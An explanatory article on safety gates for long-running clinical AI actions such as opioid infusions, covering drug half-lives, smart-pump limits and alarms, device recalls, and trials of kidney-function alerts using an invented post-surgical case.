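# Continuous safety checks on long-running clinical AI actions, such as ongoing medication

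## Why a treatment that continues needs more than one approval

A continuing action is a clinical action that keeps affecting the patient after it starts. For example, an infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein for hours after someone has decided to use it, and a repeat prescription supplies a patient with tablets for months. A chest X-ray is not a continuing action, because it is over almost as soon as it begins.

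AI systems now propose and adjust ongoing treatments and, in a few trials, start them. One way to keep this safe is to have a separate component, called a gate, decide whether an action may start and whether it may continue. At the bedside, the gate might be software that has to release an order before the pump will run. One decision at the start is enough for an X-ray but not for an infusion, mostly because of ordinary pharmacology and everyday hospital routines.

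An infusion rate that is harmless in the first hour can be too much by the tenth, because for a long while the drug enters the body faster than it leaves. The approval also rests on facts, such as the patient's weight, blood results and other medicines, that can change while the treatment runs. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for hospital leaders, describes AI agents whose actions "were appropriate for a patient who no longer exists". Even one new medicine can make an infusion more dangerous. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in its label for morphine injection that sedatives taken alongside the drug raise the risk of deep sedation, failing breathing and death. So a sleeping tablet that a night doctor prescribes at 22:00 alters the risk of a morphine infusion that a day doctor approved that morning.

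A gate that refuses an X-ray causes a delay, but one that halts an infusion is performing a medical act with its own effects. Under the FDA's label, for example, prescribers should not abruptly stop morphine in a patient who is physically dependent on it. A gate for continuing actions therefore can't treat stopping as safe in every case.

### What the gate issues and what sets it off

A patient is back on the ward after a hip operation, and her surgeon records that she should have a morphine infusion for pain. This is an approval, meaning a recorded decision by a clinician or an authorised system that a treatment is right for a particular patient.

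A permission is narrower because the gate issues it to let the action run only for a stated time and under stated conditions. As an illustration, it might last four hours, provided that she takes at least ten breaths a minute. After four hours the permission expires, even if the surgeon still thinks morphine is the right drug. The distinction matters to anyone designing a gate because the medical judgement and the permission to keep pumping can go out of date at different speeds.

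A trigger is an event or a passage of time that causes a re-check, such as a new blood result or the end of the four hours. In the re-check, the gate compares the new result with what the surgeon assumed and decides again whether the running infusion should continue.

Two older ideas, titration and closed-loop control, resemble re-checking. Titration means adjusting a dose step by step according to the patient's response. For example, a nurse raises the rate a little, waits, asks about the pain and counts the breaths. For patients with kidney failure, the FDA advises starting morphine injection below the normal dose and titrating slowly while monitoring breathing, sedation and blood pressure. In closed-loop control, a machine makes the adjustments. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes such a device as a set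 of sensors, control algorithms and actuators (the parts that deliver the drug or energy) that uses automatic feedback to hold or adjust a bodily variable. One of its examples is a system that changes the infusion rate of a blood-pressure drug as the measured pressure changes.

Neither of these settles whether the treatment should continue at all. Suppose a patient on the automatic blood-pressure system starts to bleed internally. The pressure falls, the controller raises the dose, and the pressure returns to target, so the controller detects no problem even though the patient is still bleeding. Because the controller only works out what dose will bring the pressure to target, a re-check has to cover the assumption that this drug is still the right response for this patient.

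### How a constant rate becomes a rising level

A drug's half-life is the time its concentration in the body takes to fall by half. If the half-life is three hours and a nurse stops the pump at noon, half of the noon level remains at 15:00 and a quarter at 18:00.

For most drugs, the body removes a fixed fraction per hour, so it removes more as the blood level climbs. If the pump runs at a constant rate, the body eventually removes the drug as fast as the pump delivers it, and the level flattens. This is called steady state. StatPearls' *Elimination Half-Life of Drugs*, a chapter of an online medical reference, gives the time to reach steady state as about four to five half-lives.

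For morphine, that wait varies widely. The FDA gives 1.5 to 2 hours as the accepted half-life in normal subjects, while *Influence of aging on opioid dosing for perioperative pain management* reports 2.9 hours in younger patients and 4.5 in elderly ones. With these half-lives, if an infusion starts at 08:00, the drug level could level off by 14:00 in one patient and only around dawn the next day in another. Whoever approves the infusion at 08:00 does so hours before the patient reaches that level.

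Two formulas show how a failing organ changes the drug level. Clearance is the volume of blood the body clears of the drug per hour, and the volume of distribution is the apparent volume through which the drug spreads.

steady-state level = infusion rate ÷ clearance

half-life = 0.693 × volume of distribution ÷ clearance

The first is a rearrangement of an equation in *A method to determine pharmacokinetic parameters based on andante constant-rate intravenous infusion*, and the second comes from StatPearls. If clearance halves and the infusion rate stays the same, the eventual drug level doubles. The half-life also doubles, so the level takes twice as long to get there, which means the patient can look fine for hours after the rate has become too high.

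StatPearls cautions that these two formulas assume the body behaves as a single well-mixed compartment, with healthy kidneys and liver and no interacting drugs. Hospital patients seldom fit that description, so a gate built on the formulas can rely on them for the direction and rough timing of a change, but not as a dosing rule.

Kidney function is the usual worry with opioids. According to *Management of acute and post-operative pain in chronic kidney disease*, the kidneys excrete most opioids or their breakdown products, and doses often need adjusting once the estimated filtration rate drops below 50 ml a minute. With morphine, the danger comes largely from a breakdown product, morphine-6-glucuronide, which builds up when the kidneys work poorly and can stop a patient breathing. *The Changing Use of Intravenous Opioids in an Emergency Department* describes a hospital whose measures included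 having pharmacists check orders, which limited morphine for emergency patients with poor kidney function. This check is sensible, but because it happens only when the drug is ordered, it can't protect a patient whose kidneys fail later that day.

### Three kinds of AI involvement

How much re-checking falls to the gate depends on how much the AI system does by itself.

An AI system may only advise, leaving a clinician to decide and act. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an example, "Chart with Art" from the record-system vendor Epic, which can search a patient's data and fill in sets of orders in advance. The guide reasonably treats this as a step beyond pure advice, but a filled-in order remains a proposal until someone signs it. This makes the clinician the safeguard. According to the guide, however, a clinician who has approved 200 AI recommendations without incident is likely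 to look less carefully at the next. Continuing treatments have a further gap, because a system that gives advice on Monday gives none on Tuesday unless someone asks again.

The system may also adjust a dose within set bounds. Automatic insulin delivery, which the FDA lists among its closed-loop examples, changes the insulin dose according to glucose readings, without a clinician deciding on each change. In its guidance, the FDA counts the time saved on simple manual readjustments as a benefit, but warns that less clinician involvement brings hazards, including flawed algorithms and users who trust the automation without verifying it. A nurse who comes to change a rate also sees the patient, so automating that task removes an informal re-check.

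Insulin is ahead of most other drugs in this respect. *Current status and future outlook of artificial intelligence and automation* (Ibrahim, Elkomy and colleagues, 2026), a review of papers from 2020 to 2025, found that most AI-enabled systems for intravenous infusion were prototypes, and that most could detect a problem but left a clinician to change the rate. It identified one closed-loop AI system, which had no clinical validation. The FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine-learned controllers in its guidance and asks manufacturers to discuss them with the agency.

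The third possibility is that the system acts without case-by-case review. In Utah, the company Nolla Health is testing an app that prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions without prior review, and a physician checks them weekly. After that, a physician spot-checks at least a tenth of them each month. The app moves from advising to acting because the timing of human review changes, not because it prescribes anything different. Once that review happens after a prescription is sent, only a gate can stop the prescription beforehand.

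### Seconds, hours, months

A drug such as noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels, works within a minute or two and wears off within minutes. If the infusion rate is wrong, the bedside monitor shows it nearly at once, and a correction works just as fast. But no doctor can re-approve the rate every thirty seconds, and the FDA cites this kind of time pressure as a reason to automate. A safety check at this speed has to use live measurements, and it cannot suspend the drug while it waits for someone to answer a message, because the patient's blood pressure may collapse.

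The drug in an opioid infusion builds up over hours before it slows a patient's breathing, but once breathing slows, minutes matter. The gradual build-up leaves time for a laboratory result to arrive and for a person to read it. It also means that visible signs appear late and that recovery is slow, because the body takes time to clear the drug.

A repeat prescription poses the same problem over months. Utah's pilot of AI-assisted renewals covers supplies of 30, 60 or 90 days, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In 90 days a patient can become pregnant, lose kidney function or get a conflicting drug from another doctor. Patients at home have no monitor, and often there is no new data unless someone orders a test. Warfarin, a blood thinner, is one of the better-monitored drugs because patients have regular blood tests of how fast their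 blood clots. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that would follow those results, look at the trend as well as the latest value, and search for causes such as a missed dose or a new medicine. It would still need human consent before any change of dose. Most long-term medicines don't come with regular test results, so a gate would first have to obtain data to check.

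### An infusion at 14:00

The patient, the drug and the numbers in this case are invented.

At 08:00 a doctor approves an opioid infusion for a patient recovering from surgery. The kidneys clear this drug, so the doctor checks the morning's creatinine, a muscle waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The level is normal. An AI system will adjust the infusion rate within set bounds, based on the patient's pain scores and breathing. The gate lets the infusion start.

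At 14:00 a new creatinine result comes back at double the first. Muscle makes creatinine at a fairly constant rate, and its level, like the drug's, is the rate of input divided by clearance, so twice the level means roughly half the clearance. The body is now clearing the opioid at about half the former rate. The patient is comfortable and breathing normally, so the AI system has left the infusion rate alone. The pump is running as programmed, and no alarm sounds.

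Suppose that the drug has a half-life of three hours in healthy kidneys, that the infusion began with no extra first dose, and that clearance halved all at once at 14:00. If the rate stays where it is, the blood level, as a percentage of the steady level that the doctor intended, runs like this:

| Time | Kidneys stay normal | Clearance halves at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 75 | 75 |
| 16:00 | 84 | 101 |
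| 20:00 | 94 | 138 |
| 02:00 | 98 | 169 |
| 08:00 next day | 100 | 184 |

At 14:00 the level is still a quarter below the intended one, so nothing at the bedside looks wrong. It passes the intended level at about 16:00 and keeps climbing towards double. The sudden halving is a simplification. Creatinine takes time to build up, so real kidneys would have begun to fail before the result showed it, and the true level at 14:00 would be higher than 75.

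The AI system may well cut the rate when it detects that the patient's breathing has slowed, but the drug level would still take time to fall. Even if the pump stopped altogether at 20:00, the level would not return to the one the doctor intended until about 22:45, because the half-life is now six hours. A re-check triggered by the creatinine result would have come six hours earlier, while the level was still below the intended one.

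## What infusion-pump limits and alarms check

The pump in the 14:00 case raised no alarm because nothing it checks had changed. It could easily have been a smart pump, an infusion pump whose software compares the programmed dose with preset limits. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 89.5% of US hospitals reported using smart pumps in 2018. A gate in a US hospital would therefore usually add to existing limits and alarms.

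### Limits at the moment of programming

The limits come from a drug library, a hospital's own list of standard concentrations and safe dose ranges for the drugs its pumps deliver. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examines the pumps in a neonatal intensive care unit in Cincinnati. Doctors, pharmacists and nurse practitioners there had built a library of 158 medications, which the hospital updated four or five times a year.

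A nurse who sets up an infusion picks the drug from the library and enters the dose. She cannot override a hard limit, so if the dose is beyond it, she must enter another dose or stop using the library. A soft limit only triggers a warning, and the infusion starts once she confirms the dose. In the Cincinnati library, 60% of entries had a hard maximum. For the other 40%, even a dose mistyped as far too high would have triggered at most a warning.

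Some pumps also warn when a new rate differs from the current one by more than a set percentage. This single-step rate change alert is meant to catch large unintended changes, so it is better suited to catching a nurse's slips than to checking an AI system that adjusts doses in small steps. If the threshold were 50%, an AI system could raise the rate by 10% eight times, more than doubling it, without triggering the alert. Only the limits on the dose itself could then stop further increases.

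Soft limits have a similar weakness, because they depend on a person reading the warning. If software enters the rate through a data link, the designer has to decide who reads the warning, because a soft limit has no effect if the software confirms the warning itself.

Staff can also bypass the drug library by running the pump in basic mode. They enter the rate by hand without selecting a drug, so the pump has no dose limit to apply.

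All of these checks run when somebody programs the pump or changes the dose. If nobody touches the pump for ten hours, it doesn't compare the dose with the library in that time.

### Alarms during delivery

Once the drug is flowing, a different set of checks takes over.

| Check | What the pump compares or measures | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard and soft limits | Programmed dose against the drug library | At the start and at each change |
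| Rate-change alert | New rate against current rate | At each change |
| Blocked line | Pressure in the tubing | Throughout delivery |
| Air in the line | Bubbles passing a sensor | Throughout delivery |
| Empty container | Volume pumped against the volume entered, or loss of flow from the bag | Throughout delivery |
| Battery | Remaining charge | Throughout delivery |

The continuous alarms all concern the equipment. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) points out that smart pumps cannot detect changes in the patient's condition or accidental changes in the drug's concentration. If a pharmacist makes up the bag at twice the intended strength, the patient gets twice the intended dose even though the pump runs at the programmed rate. Some opioid pumps pause when a separate monitor detects that the patient's breathing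 is failing, but a standard pump takes no measurements from the patient.

### Why the pump is silent at 14:00

In the running case, the nurse started the pump at 08:00 with a dose inside the limits. The AI system has not changed the rate, so the pump has not checked the dose against those limits since. The line is clear, the bag is half full and the battery is charged. The laboratory has sent the creatinine result to the health record, but the pump cannot receive it.

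Another problem is that a pump limit caps the infusion rate, whereas the patient's drug level depends on the rate divided by clearance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the library's hard limit for this opioid is 10 mg an hour and the infusion is running at 6 mg an hour. If the patient's clearance halves, that infusion will eventually produce the same drug level as 12 mg an hour would in a patient with healthy kidneys. The pump would refuse a rate of 12 mg an hour, but it lets this infusion continue because 6 mg an hour is within the limit.

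*Centralized Pump Monitoring System* (Chindamorragot, Suitthimeathegorn and Garg, 2024) explains that hospitals can tailor libraries to care areas, patient groups or body weight. A hospital could therefore create a separate library entry, with lower limits, for patients with kidney failure. But this patient's kidneys were normal at 08:00, so the nurse would have picked the ordinary entry, and the pump would still be using it at 14:00.

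### How often staff override the warnings

Three studies give counts from real wards.

| Study | Setting | Infusions | Overrides | Stopped by a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souza and colleagues | 90 institutions, 2014–2020 | 13.7 million | 96.4% of soft-limit and rate-change alerts | 289,650 |
| Melton and colleagues | One neonatal intensive care unit, 2014–2016 | Over 370,000 starts | 73.6% of all alerts | 160 above the maximum |
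| Narváez-Martínez and colleagues | Five adult intensive care units in Bogotá, 2023 | 35,738 | 9,995 overrides | 5,589 |

The largest study is new, but it uses older data from a single brand of pump. All of its authors work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer.

Some of the 96% override rate may be due to alert fatigue, the fall in attention to alerts when many of them need no action. But an override is not necessarily careless. Souza and colleagues recorded about 33 alerts per 100 library infusions, and 20 of those were rate-change alerts, which a nurse can set off by titrating a drug as ordered. Staff changed the programming after roughly one in 28 of the warnings they could override. Hospitals that ran more of their infusions through the library did not have significantly lower override rates, so getting staff to use the library doesn't by itself make its warnings more useful.

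The alerts were also unevenly spread across patients. In one month in Cincinnati, a single patient accounted for 75% of all alerts in the unit, including all 415 for the opioid hydromorphone. The staff had presumably decided that this baby needed more than the usual dose, but the pumps kept repeating the same warning. For some high-risk drugs, including fentanyl and morphine, staff corrected or cancelled the infusion after as few as 10 to 20% of alerts. A gate could avoid most of the repeated warnings by storing the first override with its reason and warning again only when something about the patient had changed.

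The errors that pumps catch are better evidence of their value. In Cincinnati, Melton and colleagues found attempts to run drugs at up to 29 times the hard maximum, and staff changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after a warning at the soft maximum. In Bogotá, someone tried to program midazolam, a sedative, at 200 mg an hour when the limit was 15. Another entry set noradrenaline at 280 micrograms per kilogram a minute, 350 times the limit.

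Not all of these were near-disasters. Of the 20 hard stops the Cincinnati researchers examined closely, five seemed to be nurses running the pump fast to fill new tubing with fluid. The Bogotá paper reports 76% prevention of potential adverse events, but that figure matches the share of blocks, in a breakdown by drug, that involved midazolam, fentanyl or noradrenaline, and doesn't measure harm avoided. Souza and colleagues say their data cannot show whether a dose would have hurt anyone if it had not been corrected.

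Limits also protect only the infusions that go through the library. About a third of infusions in Bogotá ran in basic mode, outside the library, during its first year. In Cincinnati the figure was 13%, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids nurses used. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* cites research that found errors in 60% of pump infusions, including unused drug libraries, wrong rates and incomplete labels. Designers who want every infusion checked should expect staff to bypass the check whenever it doesn't fit their work.

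Counts of alarms during delivery are harder to find. *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system* (Tong, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports some from two hospital wards in China, although these wards used gravity drips with drop-counting sensors instead of pumps. The system warned of a blockage or a wrong rate 85,322 times, which was 74% of all its alerts. If all the alerts came from the one year the study followed after installation, the 99 beds averaged about three alerts each per day. Nurses resolved each alert quickly, in 2.12 minutes on average, but alerts this frequent still require many trips to the bedside, and every extra alert from a gate would add to the same nurses' work.

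### When the delivered dose is not the programmed one

Many pumps squeeze a length of soft tubing and calculate the volume delivered from the movement of the mechanism, assuming that the tubing keeps its shape. If the tubing has lost its shape, the same movement pushes less fluid than the pump records.

According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* notice, Baxter's Novum IQ large-volume pump may deliver less than the new rate when a nurse more than doubles a running rate. The shortfall grows with the size of the increase and the time spent at the lower rate, and in the worst case the pump delivers no drug. Baxter had reported 79 serious injuries and two deaths associated with the issue, and in December 2025 the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. A separate FDA notice covers the same pump after a long standby, when compressed tubing can cut delivery by up to half.

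This fault would be dangerous if an AI system were adjusting the infusion rate automatically. Suppose the system more than doubles the rate of noradrenaline because the patient's blood pressure is falling. The pressure doesn't respond, so the system raises the rate again. It has no sign that the first increase never reached the patient. If a nurse then replaces the tubing, the patient gets the full dose at once.

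Baxter (2023) announced that its Novum IQ syringe pump might display "Infusion Complete" with fluid still in the syringe, after one or more blocked-line alarms. If this happened, a safety check that took its dose history from the pump would record the infusion as finished, even though the patient had received only part of it.

Alarms can also come late. A pump detects a blockage between itself and the patient by the rise in pressure, which builds slowly at very low flow rates. In 2025 the FDA's *Update on Alert* for BD's Alaris pumps gave new alarm delays for some tubing sets with filters. At rates below 1 ml an hour, the alarm for this kind of blockage could take up to 1 hour 57 minutes, rather than the 59 minutes or less stated in the manual. For a blockage between the bag and the pump, the delay could reach 3 hours 44 minutes. A patient on noradrenaline would be in danger long before the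 alarm. Clearing the line then releases the trapped fluid all at once, up to 0.9 ml with these sets, which is nearly two hours' worth of drug at 0.5 ml an hour.

*FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026) reports that BD has since found even worse performance in some cases. BD's latest letter replaces the 2025 figures. As of August 2026, the company had reported no serious injuries or deaths from the problem. The FDA worries that staff may not recognise the pump as the cause when a patient's condition changes. *FDA Early Alert Issued After Cardinal Health Updates Instructions for Presource Packs* (2026) adds that newborns and critically ill patients are the most exposed, because they are more likely to receive drugs at such low rates or in such small volumes.

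A gate should therefore check the pump's reported dose against a second source, such as the volume left in the syringe or a drop sensor like the one on the Chinese wards. If the two disagree, the gate can't determine whether an unexpected blood pressure is due to the patient's condition or a problem in the tubing.

### Central screens and links to the health record

Many hospitals connect their pumps to a network. Central pump monitoring shows the state of all the pumps on one screen, usually at the nurses' station, so a nurse can see which pump has a blocked line before walking to the bed. When Chindamorragot and colleagues surveyed 91 nurses at a hospital in Thailand, 93% reported fewer trips to patients' rooms to check on pumps. The study measured opinions, not patient outcomes, and two of its three authors work for Terumo, a medical-device company. Central monitoring may still plausibly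 save nurses time, but fewer trips also mean fewer informal re-checks of the patient.

Linking a pump to the health record can catch errors that dose limits miss. The link can send the doctor's order straight to the pump and send infusion data back to the patient's record. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, by an expert panel, notes that pumps rely on the user to enter the right information and connect the right patient. If a nurse programs 8 mg an hour instead of the ordered 6 and the limit is 10, the pump accepts it, but a comparison with the order would catch the mistake.

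Hospitals sometimes call such a link a "closed loop" system. The term is confusing because the loop connects the order, the pump and the record. It doesn't measure the drug's effect, so it isn't closed-loop control. In the running case, it would correctly confirm at 14:00 that the pump is delivering the ordered dose, but that wouldn't help.

Software links to pumps can also introduce faults. HealthExec's *FDA issues two serious patient safety alerts* describes how backlogs in BD software that sends programming requests to Alaris pumps could cause outdated requests to upload, with the wrong rate, dose or volume. The FDA gave this problem its most serious classification too, although nobody had reported an injury. An order that was right at 08:00 can be dangerous if it reaches the pump at 14:00, so any instruction from a gate to a pump needs an expiry time after which the pump will reject it.

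### The case for leaving safety to simple limits

A sceptic could argue from this record that a hospital should set its pump limits well and add nothing else. A hard limit is one number stored in the pump. It works when the network is down and doesn't depend on a laboratory result that may be out of date, and an engineer can test it in minutes. It also applies whatever the reason for a wrong dose, so it would stop an AI system with a faulty model just as it stopped the person who entered 200 mg of midazolam. More elaborate checks would send more warnings to staff who already override most of them, and would add software that could fail. They would also bring little benefit, since Ibrahim and colleagues judge the links between devices to be underdeveloped.

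Simple limits occasionally fail. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) covers 13,613 pumps that might start delivery without showing a soft-limit alert. Acting locally doesn't guarantee safety either. An FDA *Infusion Pump Correction* for the Ivenix pump describes a false battery reading that could set off an alarm that shuts the pump down within five minutes unless someone plugs it in. These faults don't much weaken the sceptic's argument, because a manufacturer can find and fix them.

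The limit stays the same when the patient's condition changes. Once clearance has halved, the hospital would need a limit of 5 mg an hour to prevent the drug level that the 10 mg limit was meant to prevent. But a 5 mg limit at 08:00 would have blocked the 6 mg an hour that the patient needed then. No fixed limit suits both times, and choosing the right one requires the creatinine result.

So the hard limit should stay in the pump, where neither the AI system nor the gate can raise it, and the gate should handle the facts that change. The gate could send the pump a lower cap when the creatinine result arrives. The pump would check that the message was recent and meant for this patient, then enforce the new cap by itself, even if the network failed afterward. The pump would need to be able to accept such messages, and somebody would have to decide what happens to an infusion already running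 above the new cap, since suddenly cutting an opioid can also do harm. The gate would get the creatinine result from the health record, which already supplies some of the same data to alerts on doctors' orders.

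## What clinical decision support alerts check

Clinical decision support is software in the health record that shows clinicians warnings or advice about a particular patient. Unlike a pump, it can use laboratory results. Some alerts appear while a doctor is ordering a drug. Others appear later, when a new result makes an active order unsafe, and only these re-check a continuing treatment.

### Alerts while a doctor is ordering

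At 08:00 the doctor enters the order for the opioid infusion. The software uses the latest creatinine result to estimate kidney function, then compares the dose with the usual one for that level of function. Both the creatinine and the dose are normal, so the software correctly shows no alert at that time.

This check could have helped if the creatinine had been high. *Guided medication dosing for inpatients with renal insufficiency* describes software that showed doctors a dose already adjusted for the patient's kidney function. Sonoda (2025), in *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs*, a review of such tools, reports that 67% of doses suited the patient's kidney function when the software showed the adjusted dose, compared with 54% when it didn't.

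How hard an alert is to ignore also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that in a hospital that screened prescriptions before dispensing, mandatory alerts intercepted 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. Hard and soft limits on a pump show a similar pattern.

None of these checks runs again at 14:00, because nobody is ordering anything.

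### Alerts when a new result arrives

At 14:00 the laboratory files the result showing that creatinine has doubled. Software that monitors active orders can match the new result against a list of drugs that the kidneys clear, find the opioid infusion and prepare an alert. In doing so, the software re-checks a running treatment, but it only produces a message.

An alert may also go unseen until someone opens the patient's record. In the ELAIA-2 trial, reported in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) used a pop-up that appeared when a prescriber opened the record's order-entry page. If nobody opens that page for the patient in the running case until the evening round at 18:00, the drug level will by then have reached 121% of the intended level, on the assumptions used earlier. An AI system that adjusts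 the infusion rate could lengthen the delay, since staff would have fewer reasons to open the page. A designer can avoid this by sending the alert directly to someone, as in a system tested by Kuperman, Teich and colleagues that detected critical laboratory results and paged the responsible physician.

Awdishu and colleagues, whose trial Sonoda describes, tested both kinds of kidney alert by randomly assigning physicians to receive them or to work as usual. At the time of ordering, physicians adjusted the dose in 55.6% of cases with alerts and 21.5% without. When kidney function changed later, they made an appropriate change in 10.9% of cases with alerts and 4% without. Both kinds of alert made a response more than two and a half times as likely, but physicians still made no appropriate change in about nine in ten cases with later alerts. They probably respond less to later alerts because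 these interrupt other work and require them to revisit a decision, which may be a colleague's, whereas a physician placing an order already has the dose on the screen.

### Three studies of later alerts in adults

Rind, Safran and colleagues (1994), in *Effect of computer-based alerts on the treatment and outcomes of hospitalized patients*, studied almost exactly the situation at 14:00. Their software alerted physicians when creatinine rose in a patient taking a drug that the kidneys clear or that can damage them. They found 1,573 such rises in 20,228 hospital stays. They compared periods with and without alerts, so other changes in the hospital could have contributed to the results.

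The two ELAIA trials are stronger evidence because they assigned patients at random. Both enrolled adults in the Yale New Haven Health System with acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in kidney function that the researchers detected from rising creatinine. ELAIA-1 randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*). Its pop-up showed that the patient had a kidney injury and linked to a set of tests, but included no advice about the patient's own drugs.

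ELAIA-2 tested a more specific alert in a trial of 5,060 patients at four hospitals. Each patient had an active order for at least one of three types of drug: anti-inflammatory painkillers, blood-pressure drugs that act on the renin-angiotensin system, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The alert named the drug, showed the creatinine trend and linked to the page where the prescriber could stop the order.

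| Study | What doctors did, with and without alerts | What happened to patients, with and without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Rind and colleagues | Changed or stopped the drug 21.6 hours sooner on average | Serious kidney impairment 0.45 times as likely in those on kidney-damaging drugs |
| ELAIA-1 | Recorded the kidney injury in 70.0% v 63.0% of patients | 21.3% v 20.9% had worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days |
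| ELAIA-2 | Stopped one of the drugs within 24 hours in 61.1% v 55.9% | 23.1% v 25.3% had worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days |

Chance could explain the difference in patient outcomes in both ELAIA trials. The 1994 result is much more encouraging but imprecise, since the data are consistent with a fall in risk of anywhere from 6% to 78%.

Studies of alerts for acute kidney injury have had mixed results. *Does acute kidney injury alerting improve patient outcomes?*, a before-and-after study, found that deaths in hospital fell and doctors stopped harmful drugs more often after alerts began. An earlier randomised trial of 2,393 adults, which *For Whom the Bell Tolls* summarises, found no difference in outcomes or in the number of kidney-damaging drugs that doctors prescribed. The randomised trial deserves more weight, because hospitals often improve other care when they introduce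 alerts, and those improvements could explain the fall in deaths.

### Why prescribing can improve without helping patients

Part of the explanation is that the alert changed treatment for few patients. In ELAIA-2, it led doctors to stop a drug in about five more patients out of every hundred. If stopping the drug halved those patients' risk of a bad outcome, which would be a large effect for one drug, the alerts would prevent six or seven bad outcomes among 1,000 patients, out of about 253 expected without alerts. Wilson and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall of about a fifth, or roughly 50 of those 253, so it could easily have missed a real but small benefit.

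The alert also made little difference for drugs that doctors usually stopped without it. They stopped the anti-inflammatory painkillers in 79% of patients without an alert and 82% of patients with one.

Stopping a drug can also do less good than expected. Alerts raised the rate of stopping the blood-pressure drugs from 62% to 71% but had no effect on outcomes. These drugs lower the kidneys' filtration rate but may improve the kidneys' blood supply, and the researchers suggest the two effects cancelled out. Alerts did seem to help patients taking proton pump inhibitors, of whom 27% had a bad outcome with alerts and 31% without. But the researchers estimated that stopping the drug accounted for only about a tenth of that difference. The rest may have come from other changes in care, or the whole difference may be due to chance.

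The ELAIA trials measured whether patients' kidney function worsened, whether they needed dialysis and whether they died. In the running case, the danger at 14:00 is slowed breathing, which a prompt dose reduction could prevent without improving the kidneys at all. The ELAIA results are therefore good evidence that a kidney alert seldom improves kidney outcomes, but weak evidence about whether a re-check would prevent an opioid overdose.

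### More deaths at two hospitals

ELAIA-1 also found a higher death rate in the alert group at the two non-teaching hospitals. Among the 765 patients there, 15.6% of the alert group (59 patients) died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care group (33 patients). The four teaching hospitals had no such increase.

Wilson and colleagues checked whether too much intravenous fluid, poor responses by certain kinds of staff, or overload from other alerts could explain the deaths, but none of these did. They suggest that the alerts they studied may have distracted staff from more important care or pushed them to act when nothing was needed.

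The finding could still be due to chance, because the researchers split the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and they call it a hypothesis. But two facts make it hard to dismiss. The excess risk of death was still 58% after adjusting for differences between the patients, down from 82%. The death rate in the usual-care group also matched the rate at the same hospitals two years before the trial, so it wasn't unusually low.

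ELAIA-2 might have answered the question, but the ethics board refused to let it run at those two hospitals. For designers, the finding means that even a message that cannot itself change the treatment needs safety testing. The researchers had enrolled patients without consent because they and the ethics boards expected the alert to carry minimal risk.

### Programmes that order the test as well

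The software can issue a later alert only if someone has ordered the blood test. If no one had measured creatinine at 14:00, there would have been no alert.

NINJA (Nephrotoxic Injury Negated by Just-in-time Action), a programme that began at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, flags children who receive three or more kidney-damaging drugs on the same day, or certain intravenous antibiotics for at least three days. Pharmacists then recommend daily creatinine tests. *Neonatal Acute Kidney Injury* describes a version for newborns in which the daily tests continue until two days after the exposure ends or until the kidney injury is over.

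According to *Navigating Multiple Challenges*, a case report that reviews the programme, exposure to these drug combinations fell from 11.63 to 7.24 per 1,000 patient-days, and kidney injury fell from 2.96 to 1.06 episodes per 1,000 patient-days. When nine hospitals adopted NINJA, kidney injury fell by less, 23.8%, according to preliminary data in *Pediatric Acute Kidney Injury*. These are comparisons over time without random assignment, but they suggest that alerts work better when paired with a test schedule and a named pharmacist.

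A hospital in North Carolina then tried a cheaper version, in which pharmacists reviewed a list of exposed children each morning and suggested safer drugs, daily tests and extra fluids. *Impact of a Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Medication-induced Kidney Injury* (Stoudemire, Akil and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 2016 to 2020. Exposure fell by 42%, from 11.3 to 6.6 patients per 1,000 patient-days, but the share of exposed children who developed kidney injury rose from 23.0% to 38.2%.

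The rise may not mean that the programme hurt children, because staff tested creatinine more often and so found more injuries, and the children who stayed on the drugs were probably sicker. But multiplying exposure by the injury rate gives about 2.6 injuries per 1,000 patient-days before the programme and 2.5 after, so detected injuries barely fell even though exposure fell a lot. Stoudemire and colleagues point out that, unlike NINJA, their programme had no real-time alerts, no required response time and no daily check that staff had followed the advice.

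Recent trials in adults have also added specialist review to alerts. In one trial, KAT-AKI, a physician and a pharmacist reviewed each new kidney injury and entered recommendations, including advice on drugs, in the patient's record within an hour. Healio's *Kidney care recommendations, not alerts, increased best practices for hospitalized adults* (2024) reports that testing and treatment increased, but HCPLive's *KAT-AKI Tailored EHR Alerts Fail to Improve AKI Management in Hospitalized Patients* reports that the combined rate of worsening kidney injury, dialysis and death did not improve.

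Acting earlier has not solved the problem either. In a trial published in 2026, a machine-learning score identified 180 patients at the University of Chicago before their kidneys had failed. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* reports that early visits from kidney specialists did not stop creatinine from rising. The score's half-day warning is of little use without an effective treatment. Koyner, who helped develop the score, told Pharmacy Times (2026) that researchers still need to find out which drug changes help such patients without causing other harm.

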